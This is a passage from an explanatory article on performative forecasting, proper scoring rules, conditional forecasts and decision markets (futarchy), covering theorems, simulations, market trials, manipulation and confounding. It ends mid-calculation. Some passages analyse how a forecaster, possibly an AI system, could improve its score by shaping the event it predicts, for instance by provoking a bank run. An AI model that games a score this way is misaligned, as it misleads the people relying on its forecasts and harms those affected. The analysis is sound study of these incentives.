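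For the Brier score, the error is at most the slope multiplied by the report's distance from one half. In the example with slope 0.2, the best report of 0.233 is 0.267 away from one half, so the bound is 0.053, which equals the report's actual error. As forecasts approach 0 or 1, the bound approaches half the slope. The logarithmic score has a tighter limit of about 0.22 times the slope. At a slope of 0.25, the forecaster could improve its score with an error of up to about 6 percentage points under the logarithmic score, compared with up to 12.5 under the Brier score.

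The logarithmic score looks less favourable for rare events. Reporting a risk of 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 100 is an error of less than one percentage point, but a reader preparing for a disaster would care that the risk is ten times higher than reported. Oesterheld and colleagues repeated their calculations for the logarithmic score with errors measured in log odds, which reflect such ratios, and found that the errors remained large when the fixed point was near 0 or 1.

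A second bound limits the distance between the best report and the fixed point. If the slope of f never exceeds some number L below 1, this distance is at most the error divided by 1 − L. In the example, 0.053 divided by 0.8 gives 0.067, which is the distance from 0.233 to 0.30. As L approaches 1, the bound becomes useless. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a response function whose only fixed point is 0.8. Above 0.8, changing the forecast has no effect. Below 0.8, lowering the forecast by one percentage point lowers the true probability by 0.97 points. A report of 0 leaves the event with a probability of only 0.024, so the expected Brier loss is 0.024, compared with 0.16 at the fixed point. The report is wrong by less than 3 percentage points, so a client who checked only accuracy would find little wrong, even though the forecaster has turned a likely event into a very unlikely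 one.

### Repairing the score for two outcomes

The bound suggests a repair. If the stake g(p) is small everywhere compared with the penalty g′(p), the best report must be close to the truth. An exponential function has this property, since the slope of e^(Kp) is K times its height. With g(p) = e^(Kp), the error can be at most the influence divided by K, and the client can make it as small as it likes by choosing a large K. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that, for two outcomes and any known limit on the forecaster's influence, some proper scoring rule keeps the error below any chosen level. (The published proof sets K at half the value it needs, a slip that does not affect the result.)

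For the event with fixed point 0.30 and slope 0.2, the best reports under three scores work out as follows:

| Score | Best report | True probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.233 | 0.287 | 0.053 |
| Logarithmic | 0.248 | 0.290 | 0.041 |
| Exponential, K = 20 | 0.3125 | 0.3025 | 0.010 |

The exponential score reverses the direction of the error, because it is always higher if the event happens. At the bank, it would favour the fixed point at 90 percent over the one at 10 percent, while the same score with the outcomes swapped would favour the one at 10 percent. A forecaster can report accurately and still choose which forecast to make accurate.

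The payments would also be very uneven. Under the exponential score, a given misreport costs the forecaster an amount proportional to e^(Kp). With K = 20, an error that costs one dollar when the true probability is 25 percent costs about $22,000 when it is 75 percent. An AI system trained with such a score would have little reason to learn about less likely events, and few clients could afford to pay a human expert this way. If the slope were 1 and the client wanted the same accuracy, K would be 100, and the ratio between the two costs would have 22 digits.

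Oesterheld and colleagues show that other scores cannot escape this. For any proper score that keeps the error below ε for every response function with a slope of at most L, they compare the cost of the same small misreport at different true probabilities. Between probabilities a and b that are not too close to 0 or 1, the largest cost is at least

[L/(2L + 6)] × [3(L + 1)/(L + 3)]^((L + 1)(b − a)/(8ε) − 5/2)

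times the smallest. This grows exponentially as ε shrinks, but it is a weak guarantee for moderate accuracy. With L = 1 and probabilities from 25 to 75 percent, the ratio is only about 7 for an error of one percentage point, while for a tenth of a point it exceeds 10²⁰. With L = 0.2 and an error of one point, the formula gives less than 1, which rules out nothing. The theorem therefore shows that near-perfect accuracy requires absurd stakes. It leaves open whether a more practical score could achieve one-point accuracy against a forecaster with modest influence.

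### Three or more outcomes

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three outcomes, even extremely high stakes cannot always prevent errors. For any limit above zero on how much a prediction can influence the outcome, there is an error that no proper scoring rule can prevent in every case.

Forecasts over three outcomes form a triangle, and the score an honest forecaster expects is a surface above it, not a curve as with two outcomes. The surface has contour lines, along which an honest forecaster would earn the same score. With two outcomes, a forecaster can misreport in only one dimension, and the exponential score makes the penalty for doing so large relative to what the forecaster could gain by influencing the outcome, but a third outcome also lets it misreport along a contour.

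The proof constructs a world that rewards this sideways move. The further the report moves along a certain contour, the further the true probabilities move uphill, towards distributions that score better. The proof uses a stretch of contour where the uphill direction hardly turns, so the forecaster loses less by misreporting sideways than it gains from the better distribution. Any report close enough to the truth scores lower than this misreport. The client cannot fix this by changing the score, because every strictly convex surface over the triangle has such a stretch of contour.

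Some error is unavoidable, but it may be small. For a forecaster with little influence, the proof guarantees an error of only about 0.013 times the slope, measured as the Euclidean distance between the reported and true probabilities (the square root of the sum of their squared differences). The upper bound for the Brier score with three outcomes is about 0.82 times the slope, more than sixty times as large. The theorem therefore does not rule out a score that does better than Brier.

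### What the simulations found

Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best reports for many simple response functions under the Brier score to see how large the errors are in typical cases. With two outcomes, they used straight lines with slopes from 0 to 1. The worst error matched the theoretical limit up to a slope of one half, where a forecaster could gain from an error of 25 percentage points. The worst error shrank at steeper slopes, because the truth then follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme report is nearly right.

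The researchers generated 1,000 random response functions for five outcomes. Each function gave the true probabilities that would result if the forecaster declared any one outcome certain. For other forecasts, it averaged those probabilities, weighted by the probability the forecast gave each outcome. They stopped 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes, leaving 948.

| Euclidean distance from the best report to | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
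|---|---|---|---|---|
| the true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Moving 7 percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of roughly 0.1. The error correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from a forecast giving all five outcomes equal chances (0.41) than with the strength of the forecaster's influence (0.31). The general bound, which is based on influence alone, exceeded the actual error by 0.40 on average. A version that also uses the report exceeded it by only 0.06, but a client can calculate that version only after receiving the report.

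These numbers come from random mathematical functions, and real audiences may respond differently. Each column of probabilities was drawn independently at random, so declaring a different outcome certain could completely change the probabilities of the outcomes. Most published forecasts have much less influence. The simulated forecasters also knew the response function exactly and calculated the best report directly, whereas a real forecaster would have to learn how people respond. The post notes that a single yes-or-no forecast may not change much, but that influence could build up over many forecasts or over a forecast with many outcomes. The two-outcome and five-outcome simulations don't test repeated forecasts.

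### Whether accuracy is the right goal

Oesterheld and colleagues treat the performatively optimal report as a problem because it misleads the reader, but much of the machine-learning literature on performative prediction treats the same optimum as the goal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) argues that developers should look beyond stable models, which are the counterpart of fixed points. A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, but a different model might produce much better data. In one of the paper's toy examples, the stable model's expected loss can exceed the lowest achievable loss by an arbitrarily large amount. The paper also describes a student who hears that she will probably fail an exam, stops studying and fails, which makes the prediction stable even though the outcome is bad for her.

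The disagreement is partly about what the loss measures. If it measures something people want less of, they may want it reduced by changing the world. A forecasting score measures how well the forecaster predicted, and a world that is easy to predict need not be a good one. The bank's depositors are worse off when the forecaster improves its score by causing a run. A fixed point can be just as harmful, as in the student's case. Some training methods settle on fixed points without ranking them by score, so the result depends on where training started.

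These theorems all let the forecast affect the event in almost any way, which is partly why they are so discouraging. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a more precise model of f could support stronger guarantees. In one such case, described in the post, a forecast affects the world only by informing the client's decision, and some scoring rules do reward perfectly accurate reports.

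## Forecasts conditional on a decision and markets that void bets

A client can limit a forecaster's influence by asking for a conditional forecast, with one answer for each available decision. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains that a forecast influences events through people's reaction to it, so conditioning on the reaction removes the influence. Climate scientists make conditional forecasts when they predict global temperatures under several air pollution scenarios.

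### When a correct forecast must exist

In the stylised epidemic of Boeken and colleagues, no single forecast could be correct, but a conditional forecast was correct. It predicted many cases without distancing and few with it. If policy makers respond by choosing distancing, few cases follow, as forecast. The forecast of many cases without distancing is also correct, although nobody will see it confirmed.

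Boeken and colleagues call a conditional forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about every action that the decision maker has some chance of taking. They call it *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the remaining actions, whose outcomes will never be observed.

Their first theorem applies when a client knows which things influence which, but not how strongly or in what way. A correct conditional forecast is then guaranteed to exist if and only if conditioning on the action blocks every path between the forecast and the outcome. When every path is blocked, the target is forecast-invariant and exactly one conditional forecast is correct, so the forecaster cannot choose among several as it could in the bank example. If a path stays open, no correct forecast exists in at least one world consistent with the client's knowledge, though correct forecasts may exist in others,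 as the bank's three fixed points show. The same condition applies if the client asks only for observational correctness.

A forecast conditional on a decision can still directly change the probability it estimates, as when a gloomy forecast discourages a project's staff. It can also change that probability by affecting only the decision. Suppose policy makers impose distancing if either the published forecast or confidential hospital reports are alarming. After an alarming forecast, they impose distancing regardless of the reports, so their decision reveals nothing about them. After a reassuring forecast, they impose distancing only if the reports are bad, so distancing suggests a larger outbreak. The chance of many cases given distancing therefore depends on what the forecaster published.

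A forecast can also still affect the outcome if the client describes the actions too coarsely. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant without specifying what she would order there. If the forecaster predicts that she will not enjoy a restaurant, she may order something cheap when she gets there. Suppose, for illustration, that she has an 80 percent chance of enjoying the restaurant's speciality and a 10 percent chance of enjoying its cheapest dish, and she orders the speciality only if the forecast is at least 50 percent. Either 80 or 10 percent would then be a correct forecast. A forecaster rewarded by the Brier score would choose 10 percent, because that makes the outcome easier to predict.

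The remedy is to describe the actions more finely, with one forecast for each dish at each restaurant. Hudson notes that any such division reduces the forecast's influence, but the number of forecasts grows quickly. Ten restaurants with twenty dishes each would require 200 forecasts. Boeken and colleagues mention a group of Covid-19 forecasters who took another approach and predicted only a short time ahead, before new public health measures could have much effect. This limits the forecast's influence but does not help policy makers choose between measures.

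### How a conditional market works

A client can collect conditional forecasts from many people by letting them bet. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this in *Policy Markets* in April 1996, for questions such as whether re-electing Bill Clinton would make a war more likely. People would bet on war in two markets. The organiser would call off the bets in one market if Clinton lost, and those in the other if he won. The difference between the two prices would estimate how much more or less likely war was under Clinton. Hanson called these *policy markets*, and later *decision markets*.

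Take again the decision maker who wants success and can choose action 1, which succeeds with probability 0.5, or action 2, which succeeds with probability 0.25. A decision market would work as follows:

1. The organiser opens one market for each action. If the decision maker takes action 1, a share in its market pays $1 for success and nothing for failure. Shares in the market for action 2 work in the same way.
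2. Traders buy and sell shares until a set closing time.
3. The decision maker compares the final prices and takes the action with the higher one.
4. The organiser voids every bet in the other market and returns all the money.
5. When the project succeeds or fails, the organiser pays out the bets in the remaining market.

Suppose a trader buys one share in the market for action 1 at 60 cents. The organiser holds the buyer's 60 cents and 40 cents from the seller to cover the possible payment of $1.

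| What happens | Buyer receives | Buyer's profit | Seller receives | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1, success | $1.00 | +$0.40 | $0 | −$0.40 |
| Action 1, failure | $0 | −$0.60 | $1.00 | +$0.60 |
| Action 2 | $0.60 | $0 | $0.40 | $0 |

Let a be the probability that the decision maker takes action 1, q the probability of success given that choice, and p the price. Since the buyer's profit is zero if the decision maker takes action 2, the expected profit is

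a[q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p] = a(q − p).

For any a above zero, this equals zero only when p = q, so the break-even price is the conditional probability of success. Action 1 is overpriced at 60 cents. If a is 0.8, the buyer can expect to lose 8 cents and the seller to gain 8. Traders who know the true probability will keep selling until the price reaches 50 cents. The price of action 2 should settle at 25 cents, and the decision maker will take action 1.

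The break-even price does not depend on how likely the action is, so a trader can judge action 1 without any opinion on whether the decision maker will take it. But if a, the probability of the action, is zero, every bet ends in a refund and traders neither gain nor lose at any price.

The derivation assumes that traders care only about expected profit and that one trader's bet doesn't affect the decision. It concerns the probability of success given that the decision maker takes the action, which can differ from the effect of taking it.

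### The same bet without refunds

Hanson also described a way to make these bets without calling any of them off. For each dollar deposited, the organiser issues two tokens, one worth $1 if the decision maker takes action 1 and the other worth $1 if the decision maker takes action 2. Exactly one of them will pay, so the organiser takes no risk. A holder can split the token for action 1 into one that pays $1 if action 1 succeeds and one that pays $1 if it fails. Splitting the token for action 2 in the same way gives four kinds of token, one for each combination of action and result.

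To reproduce the 60-cent bet, the trader deposits 60 cents and receives 0.6 of a token for each action. The trader then swaps the 0.6 of an action 1 token for one token that pays if action 1 succeeds, and keeps the tokens for the other actions.

| Holding | Action 1, success | Action 1, failure | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token for success with action 1 | $1.00 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.6 of a token for action 2 | $0 | $0 | $0.60 |
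| Total | $1.00 | $0 | $0.60 |

The totals match what the buyer received in the market with refunds. The price is the exchange rate between the two tokens for action 1. If the decision maker has an 80 percent chance of taking action 1, a token for action 1 is worth 80 cents. If there is a 40 percent chance that the decision maker takes action 1 and succeeds, a token for success with action 1 is worth 40 cents. Dividing 40 by 80 gives the probability of success conditional on action 1, 0.5.

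Tokens make it easier to cash in a profit early. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025), a post on the betting platform Manifold, describes a trader who buys 100 shares at 50 cents in a market with refunds and sells them at 75 cents, for an apparent profit of €25. If the decision maker then rejects the action, the platform must reverse both trades and take back the €25, so it cannot let the trader withdraw the profit or bet it elsewhere before the decision. With tokens, the trader recovers the original stake and also holds tokens worth €25 if the decision maker takes the action. The trader can sell these tokens immediately, and they should fetch about €10 if other traders think the action has a 40 percent chance of being taken.

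A token market also puts a price on the decision itself, which helps a trader who knows only that one action is better than another. A reader of the post asked whether such a trader could make money. The reply was that no bet wins in every case, but that a trader who trusts the market's odds on the decision can find one with a positive expected profit. The trader bets on success with action 1 and on failure with action 2, buying 1/a shares of the first and 1/(1 − a) of the second. By the formula above, the expected profit is

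(q₁ − q₂) − (p₁ − p₂),

where the subscripts refer to the two actions. If the prices are 40 and 35 cents but the true difference is 25 percentage points, the trader can expect to gain 20 cents without knowing either probability.

### Money that waits and prices nobody corrects

The expected gain from correcting a price is the error multiplied by the chance that the bet counts. If shares in action 1 cost 60 cents when they should cost 50, and the decision maker has an 80 percent chance of taking the action, a seller who puts up 40 cents can expect to gain 8 cents. If the chance is 5 percent, the expected gain is half a cent. In that case, the seller would do better to ignore the error if the same 40 cents could earn 3 percent, or 1.2 cents, elsewhere before the decision.

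Small traders may therefore leave a good but unpopular option underpriced. Its low price makes the decision maker unlikely to choose it, so a bet on it will probably be refunded. A trader rich enough to push its price above the others could change the decision and make the bet count, but a trader with a few dollars cannot. The Manifold post acknowledges that tokens could make this worse, because traders could see from the price for each decision which markets to avoid. For the conditional bets, it suggests automated traders that stand ready to buy and sell at a price set by a formula.

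Such automated trading needs funding, and the proposal *PIP-72* asks the token holders who govern the trading platform Velora to provide it for conditional markets on the price of Velora's token. One sample question is what the token would be worth if monthly trading volume passed a certain level in late 2025. The answer would be a conditional forecast, but it would not directly compare two available choices, because nobody can simply choose a trading volume.

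*Information Markets*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, proposes a different kind of refund. If an agency rejects a policy, traders would receive the market price just before the rejection instead of what they paid. Someone who bought at 50 cents would keep a 25-cent profit if the price had risen to 75 cents by then. This rewards traders for making the price more accurate even when the agency doesn't adopt the policy. Traders could also profit by inflating the price of a policy that is later rejected, because no outcome would show that the price was wrong, but *Information Markets* argues that careful design can prevent this.

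### From policy advice to futarchy

By 2000 Hanson had turned the idea into a proposal for a form of government. *Futarchy* proposes that voters and their representatives decide what counts as national welfare and how to measure it, while betting markets decide which policies would increase it. For each proposed policy, people would bet on future welfare if the government adopts it and if it does not. If the prices clearly implied higher welfare with the policy, it would become law.

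Hanson argues that many countries, including democracies, adopt harmful policies that some people knew in advance were mistakes. Betting gives such people a reason to speak up, and costs uninformed people money if they do the same. As evidence, Hanson notes that racetrack odds beat the predictions of racing experts, that orange juice futures improve on government weather forecasts, and that betting markets predicted Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company did. In these examples, prices did not determine which event would happen, and every bet had an outcome to settle it. They therefore support the general claim that markets gather information well more than the claim that markets can be used to choose policies.

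### The 1996 Iowa markets

The Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, had opened a conditional market two months before Hanson's 1996 page. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) describes how traders could bet on the vote each possible Republican nominee would get in that year's presidential election. Each candidate had a pair of contracts. If the party nominated Bob Dole, one Dole contract would pay $1 times his share of the two-party vote, and the other $1 times the share of his Democratic opponent, almost certainly Clinton. If the party nominated someone else, both Dole contracts would pay nothing.

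The exchange gave no refunds, so the contracts worked like split tokens. Since the two vote shares add up to 1, the combined price of a pair was the market's estimate of that candidate's chance of nomination. Dividing the price of one contract by the combined price gave the conditional vote share. If the Dole contracts cost 38 and 42 cents, for example, the estimates were an 80 percent chance of nomination for Dole and 47.5 percent of the vote if nominated.

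Traders exchanged nearly 9,000 contracts between 4 February and 13 March 1996, when the last serious rival to Dole withdrew.

| Possible nominee | Contracts traded | Days with trades | Average per trading day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamar Alexander | 1,506 | 15 | 100 |
| Bob Dole | 1,777 | 38 | 47 |
| Steve Forbes | 2,985 | 33 | 90 |
| Phil Gramm | 465 | 10 | 47 |
| Anyone else | 2,158 | 31 | 70 |

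Trading volume was no lower for the candidates who lost, but their contracts were cheap, so less money may have changed hands. On average, prices implied that Dole would lose to Clinton by 5.2 percentage points, and he lost by 9.2. They showed him ahead on only one day, by 0.3 points. They put his active rivals ahead of Clinton by an average of 0.9 points, and at least one alternative looked stronger than Dole every day. Berg and Rietz conclude that the party could have used the market to find a better nominee.

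The forecast for Dole was reasonably good, but nobody could check the others because none of those candidates ran against Clinton. Their forecasts also varied much more, which Berg and Rietz attribute partly to dividing by a small probability of nomination. Suppose a candidate has a 5 percent chance of nomination and would tie with Clinton, so the two contracts cost 2.5 cents each. If the price of the candidate's own contract rises by one cent, the conditional vote share rises from 50 to 58 percent. The same change for a candidate with a 90 percent chance of nomination adds only about half a point. With several such unstable forecasts, the highest on any given day will often be highest by luck. The gap between Dole and the average rival is therefore stronger evidence than the fact that some rival was ahead of him each day.

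### Trials with grants and films

In 2025 Optimism, an organisation that runs a blockchain network and gives grants to projects that use it, compared a form of futarchy with its usual committee, the Grants Council. According to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, forecasters had to estimate how much the value of users' deposits in each project would grow between 20 March and 12 June if the project received 100,000 of Optimism's own tokens. The contest covered 23 projects, and the five with the highest forecasts received grants.

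The projects the forecasters chose gained more deposits than those the Council chose. But Optimism attributes the difference to a single project, Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked just below its cutoff. A slightly different ranking by the Council could have erased the forecasters' advantage, so the result is weak evidence of which method would do better next time.

The forecasters also overestimated the total increase by a factor of nearly eight, predicting about $239 million when the actual figure was about $31 million, according to a comment on *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*. The comment adds that changes in token prices and exchange rates may account for part of the measured growth. Forecasts that are all too high by a similar factor can still be useful for ranking grants, but not for deciding whether a grant is worth its cost.

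Two features of the trial weaken it as a test of decision markets. Forecasters did not deposit real money, as Optimism explained beforehand, so they could not lose any by being wrong. According to an objection in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, the Council also had to rank projects like a trader, without knowing how the projects planned to use the grants, although judging such plans is central to its normal work.

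In a smaller trial by Kleros, a blockchain arbitration project, traders predicted how its cofounder Clément Lesaege would rate films. According to Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste*, four of the five films scored between 23 and 37, and *Demolition Man* scored 76. The market's estimate was closest for *Demolition Man*, the only film Lesaege had picked himself. Kleros suspects that traders priced each film as if Lesaege had chosen to watch it, and he usually chooses films he expects to like. For the next session, Kleros let him choose all the candidates.

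### Manipulating a price to change a decision

Someone who wants a particular decision may trade at a loss to move the price. Such attempts seem to fail in ordinary election markets. The University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices* reports that Berg and Rietz found that other traders soon correct manipulated prices. The Iowa exchange sells a complete set of contracts for $1, and the set pays out $1. If a manipulator pushes the combined price above $1, anyone can buy a set from the exchange and sell the contracts separately at a profit.

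This protection is weaker in a decision market. Trading complete sets keeps the total at $1, but it does not correct the prices if a manipulator raises one of a candidate's two contracts and lowers the other by the same amount. Berg and Rietz also point out that there is no conclusive evidence that prediction markets affect elections, so a manipulator has little to gain. That reasoning does not carry over to a decision market, where the price is supposed to affect the decision.

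Refunds can also make manipulation cheap. Suppose someone wants the decision maker to take action 2, which has a 25 percent chance of success, instead of action 1, which has a 50 percent chance. The manipulator could sell shares in action 1 until their price falls to 20 cents. If the attempt fails and the decision maker takes action 1, the manipulator loses an average of 30 cents on each share sold at that price. If it succeeds, the organiser refunds these trades and the manipulation costs nothing. The traders who bought the underpriced shares only get their money back, so they have little reason to push the price back up unless they expect the decision maker to take action 1. Raising the price of action 2 to 55 cents instead would be expensive, because if it worked, the decision maker would take action 2 and the overpriced bets would stand.

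A commenter on *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* argues that tokens resist manipulation better because the organiser never reverses a trade. But a manipulator can reproduce the refund exactly by keeping enough tokens for action 2, so tokens give protection only against manipulators who don't do this. Tokens do give opponents the new option of betting directly against the decision the manipulator wants. The commenter's confidence comes from a trial on Manifold that used play money to decide who would receive 1,000 units of that money. They called the manipulation in that trial "very chaotic" and were unsure whether the advantage would survive a more strategic attempt.

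## Whether conditional prices show a decision's effect

The break-even price in a decision market is the probability of success given that the decision maker takes the action. But someone choosing between actions needs the probability of success if they took the action for reasons unrelated to its prospects. These probabilities can differ so much that honest, well-informed traders recommend the worse action.

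### A board that replaces chiefs in bad times

According to Open Philanthropy, if Hanson had the money, he would open markets on the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter. Suppose one of these companies has a 50% chance of being in trouble, and the board knows whether it is but traders don't. Replacing the chief executive raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points whether or not the company is in trouble, but the board mostly does this when it is.

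| State of the firm | Success if the board replaces the chief | Success if it keeps the chief | Chance that the board replaces the chief |
|---|---|---|---|
| In trouble | 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Not in trouble | 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If the board replaces the chief, traders can infer that the firm is in trouble with probability 0.9. If it keeps the chief, that probability is 0.1. The honest prices are therefore

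- replacing: 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.45
- keeping: 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.75.

If the board decided by flipping a coin, traders would learn nothing about the firm from its decision, and the prices would be 0.65 for replacing and 0.55 for keeping. Statisticians write the probability of success given that the board chooses to replace as P(success | replace). They write the probability of success when replacement is imposed from outside, as it is by the coin, as P(success | do(replace)).

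The gap between the honest prices is −0.30. The effect of a new chief contributes +0.10, and *confounding* contributes the other −0.40. Confounding is a link between decision and outcome that comes from a common cause, or from information the decision reveals, rather than from the decision's effect. Had the old chief stayed in the cases where the board replaces him, the firm would have had a 35 percent chance of success, compared with 75 percent in the cases where the board keeps him.

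Nobody can make money by correcting these prices. A trader who knows that replacing the chief helps, and who pays 65 cents for success with a new chief, loses an average of 20 cents whenever the board makes the replacement. The confounding need not be strong to reverse the advice. If the board replaces the chief with probability a when the company is in trouble and 1 − a otherwise, the price for replacing exceeds the price for keeping by 0.6 − a. The prices therefore favor keeping the chief even if the board replaces the chief 61 percent of the time when the company is in trouble and 39 percent otherwise.

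Confounding also weakens Berg and Rietz's conclusion from the 1996 Iowa markets, where at least one rival always looked like a stronger nominee than Bob Dole. A long shot would probably have won the nomination only if he had turned out to be a better campaigner than people expected. His conditional vote share therefore reflected campaigning skill that the party could not have given him just by nominating him.

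A decision can also reveal what kind of person made it. In 2022, the blogger Dynomight, who became a prominent critic of decision markets on these grounds, discussed a play-money market on whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year. Its prices implied an 18 percent chance if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine and a 5.4 percent chance if it did not. Traders may have feared that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft. They may also have reasoned that leaders bold enough to declare one would take other risks too. The prices alone do not show how much each consideration contributed to the difference.

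### An election with no effect

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, which a writer called Anders_H posted in 2015, has an example in which the decision has no effect at all and everybody knows it. American voters are choosing between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush in 2016, and they consult a market on whether North Korea will attack the United States with a nuclear weapon. The world is in one of seven equally likely states:

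| | States in which Clinton wins | States in which Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power and attacks | 1 | 1 |
| Kim stays in power and does not attack | 1 | 1 |
| Rebels overthrow Kim and there is no attack | 1 | 2 |

Within each state, changing the winner would not change whether an attack occurs, so the probability of an attack is 2/7 whichever candidate the voters choose. But an attack occurs in one of the three states where Clinton wins and in one of the four where Bush wins. The market therefore shows a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, and voters who follow it elect Bush even though electing him does not lower the risk.

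The common cause is Kim's survival, so traders could bet on each case separately. If Kim stays, the risk is 1/2 under either candidate, and if he falls it is zero. Weighting these by the 4/7 chance that he stays gives 2/7 for both. This is the standard statistical correction for confounding, but each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of cases. Ten such causes would give 1,024 cases for each candidate, and bets on nearly all of them would be refunded. Traders might also disagree about which causes to include. A commenter pointed out that far fewer estimates are sometimes enough if the causes are sparsely connected, but was unsure how to get them from a market.

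Another commenter asked when people would learn Kim's fate. If they learn it before trading ends, the prices will reflect it and the difference between the candidates will disappear. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when the news comes after traders have bet but before the decision.

### Letting insiders trade

Years earlier, Hanson had listed the same sequence as "decision selection bias" in *Conditional Markets*, his slides for a 2002 talk. *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to Dynomight, breaks it into three steps: traders set a price, new information arrives, and the decision maker acts on that information. He says he discussed the problem as early as 1999 and published remedies in 2006. One remedy is to let people who know what the decision maker knows trade in the market.

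Full disclosure solves the problem in the board example. If directors trade until everyone knows whether the firm is in trouble, the price for replacing ends up 10 points above the price for keeping in either case. The prices are 0.40 and 0.30 if the firm is in trouble, and 0.90 and 0.80 if it is not.

Partial disclosure helps much less. Suppose insiders' trades convince everyone that the firm is in trouble with probability 0.9. If the board still kept the chief, traders would take this as a sign that the firm was doing better than they thought. The price for keeping is therefore 0.55, against 0.41 for replacing, so prices still wrongly favor keeping the chief. With these numbers, prices favor the right choice only once traders are about 97 percent sure whether the firm is in trouble. Insiders therefore have to reveal almost everything, and directors who want to keep bad news quiet have reasons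 not to reveal that much.

Hanson also believes that harmful cases are rare. *Decision Selection Bias* describes a board that knows what the company's shares would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only that the pair of values lies inside an oval on a graph. In the paper's example, dismissing the chief executive is the better choice given what the traders know, but conditional prices favour keeping him. Hanson chose the oval's shape to produce the worst case, and most of the other shapes he tried did not cause this reversal.

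This exercise shows how often the advice reverses across a set of shapes, which real decisions may not resemble. It also leaves out boards with habits like the one in the example. In that example, replacing the chief always helps, so a board that compared the exact values would do it in every case. The advice is wrong because this board dismisses chiefs when things go badly, whether or not the trouble is a reason to dismiss them.

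### When the market makes the decision

The bias disappears if the decision adds no information beyond what is already in the price. Anders_H therefore proposed that the voters commit in advance to electing whichever candidate the market's closing prices favour, with refunds for bets on the other. The decision would then depend only on those prices.

Dynomight argued in June 2025 that even this does not make traders bid what they believe about each action. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from Manifold's newsletter, describes Dynomight's example and what happened when somebody tried it. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that this is heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price when trading closes, pays $1 a share if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the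 other coin.

Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a share in coin B is worth more if traders expect to learn about coin B before the market closes. If coin B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organiser will flip it and the share will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will fall and the buyer will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market and arranged to reveal the truth about coin B 24 hours before the close. Its price quickly rose to about 90 percent. A simple calculation shows why. Let α be the chance that the market picks the wrong coin even after the revelation. The break-even price of coin B before the revelation is

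0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α],

which is $1 if α is zero and about 90 cents if it is 14 percent. But Dynomight acknowledged that the prices were right by the close. The experiment shows that prices can be misleading during trading, and the market still had what it needed to choose the better coin.

Dynomight then proposed a version in which the prices stay misleading right up to the close. Each day the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the market closes immediately. On a 2, the organiser reveals the nature of coin B, and on any other number nothing happens. The close and the revelation are equally likely to come first. If q is the probability that coin B always lands heads, and the market chooses it when the close comes first, its break-even price is

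(½q + ½q) / (½ + ½q) = 2q/(1 + q).

The price is the chance that the bet pays divided by the chance that it counts. When q = 0.59, the price is 74 cents, so the organiser will flip the worse coin if the market closes early.

A loss of one percentage point might not matter much, but the formula allows much larger losses. If coin B had only a 50 percent chance of always landing heads, it would still cost 67 cents and beat coin A. It wins whenever q is above about 43 percent. So the market could select an action that succeeds about 43 percent of the time over one that succeeds 60 percent of the time, merely because traders might soon learn more about the first.

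The Manifold newsletter objects that the first version is artificial because its odds are known exactly, the revelation is scheduled, and the market alone determines the result. The newsletter compares the problem to gerrymandering, a real defect of elections that designers can guard against. But the exact odds only simplify the arithmetic. The expectation of news drives the price up, and real decision makers often wait for news such as test results, court rulings or quarterly accounts.

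The newsletter also reports a trial in which Manifold's traders used conditional markets to choose their moves in a best-of-seven series of rock-paper-scissors. Their opponent, a user called Tumbles, fixed each move before opening the markets and could bet on them until 12 hours before each round closed. The traders won 4–3. Choosing moves at random would win such a series half the time, so the result provides very little evidence about futarchy, as the newsletter acknowledges.

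### Correct prices or only a correct ranking

A decision maker can use inaccurate prices if the best action always has the highest price, and some of Dynomight's critics argued that it does. They reasoned that buying coin B because other people will discover the truth makes sense only while its price is too low for the coin to be flipped. A trader whose own purchase would give coin B the highest price cannot assume that someone else has discovered it is the better coin, because the purchase itself would cause the flip. That trader should pay only what the coin is worth if flipped.

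The argument works when all the relevant news is out before the final trades, as in Bailey's market. It also suggests that prices for unlikely actions can be far too high without misleading anybody. For example, a drastic medical treatment might help only if a test returns a rare result. Its price can stay well above its average benefit because buyers expect a refund unless the test supports the treatment, but nobody has a reason to push its price above those of the other options before the result is known.

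It fails when the market might close before the news arrives. Take the trick coin with a 50 percent chance of heads, in the version with a random closing date. A trader with no earlier stake buys a share at 60 cents, which puts coin B just ahead of coin A. With probability 0.5 the market closes first, the organiser flips coin B, and the share is worth 50 cents on average. With probability 0.25 the revelation comes first and shows that coin B always lands heads, so the share pays $1. Otherwise the trader gets a refund. The expected profit is

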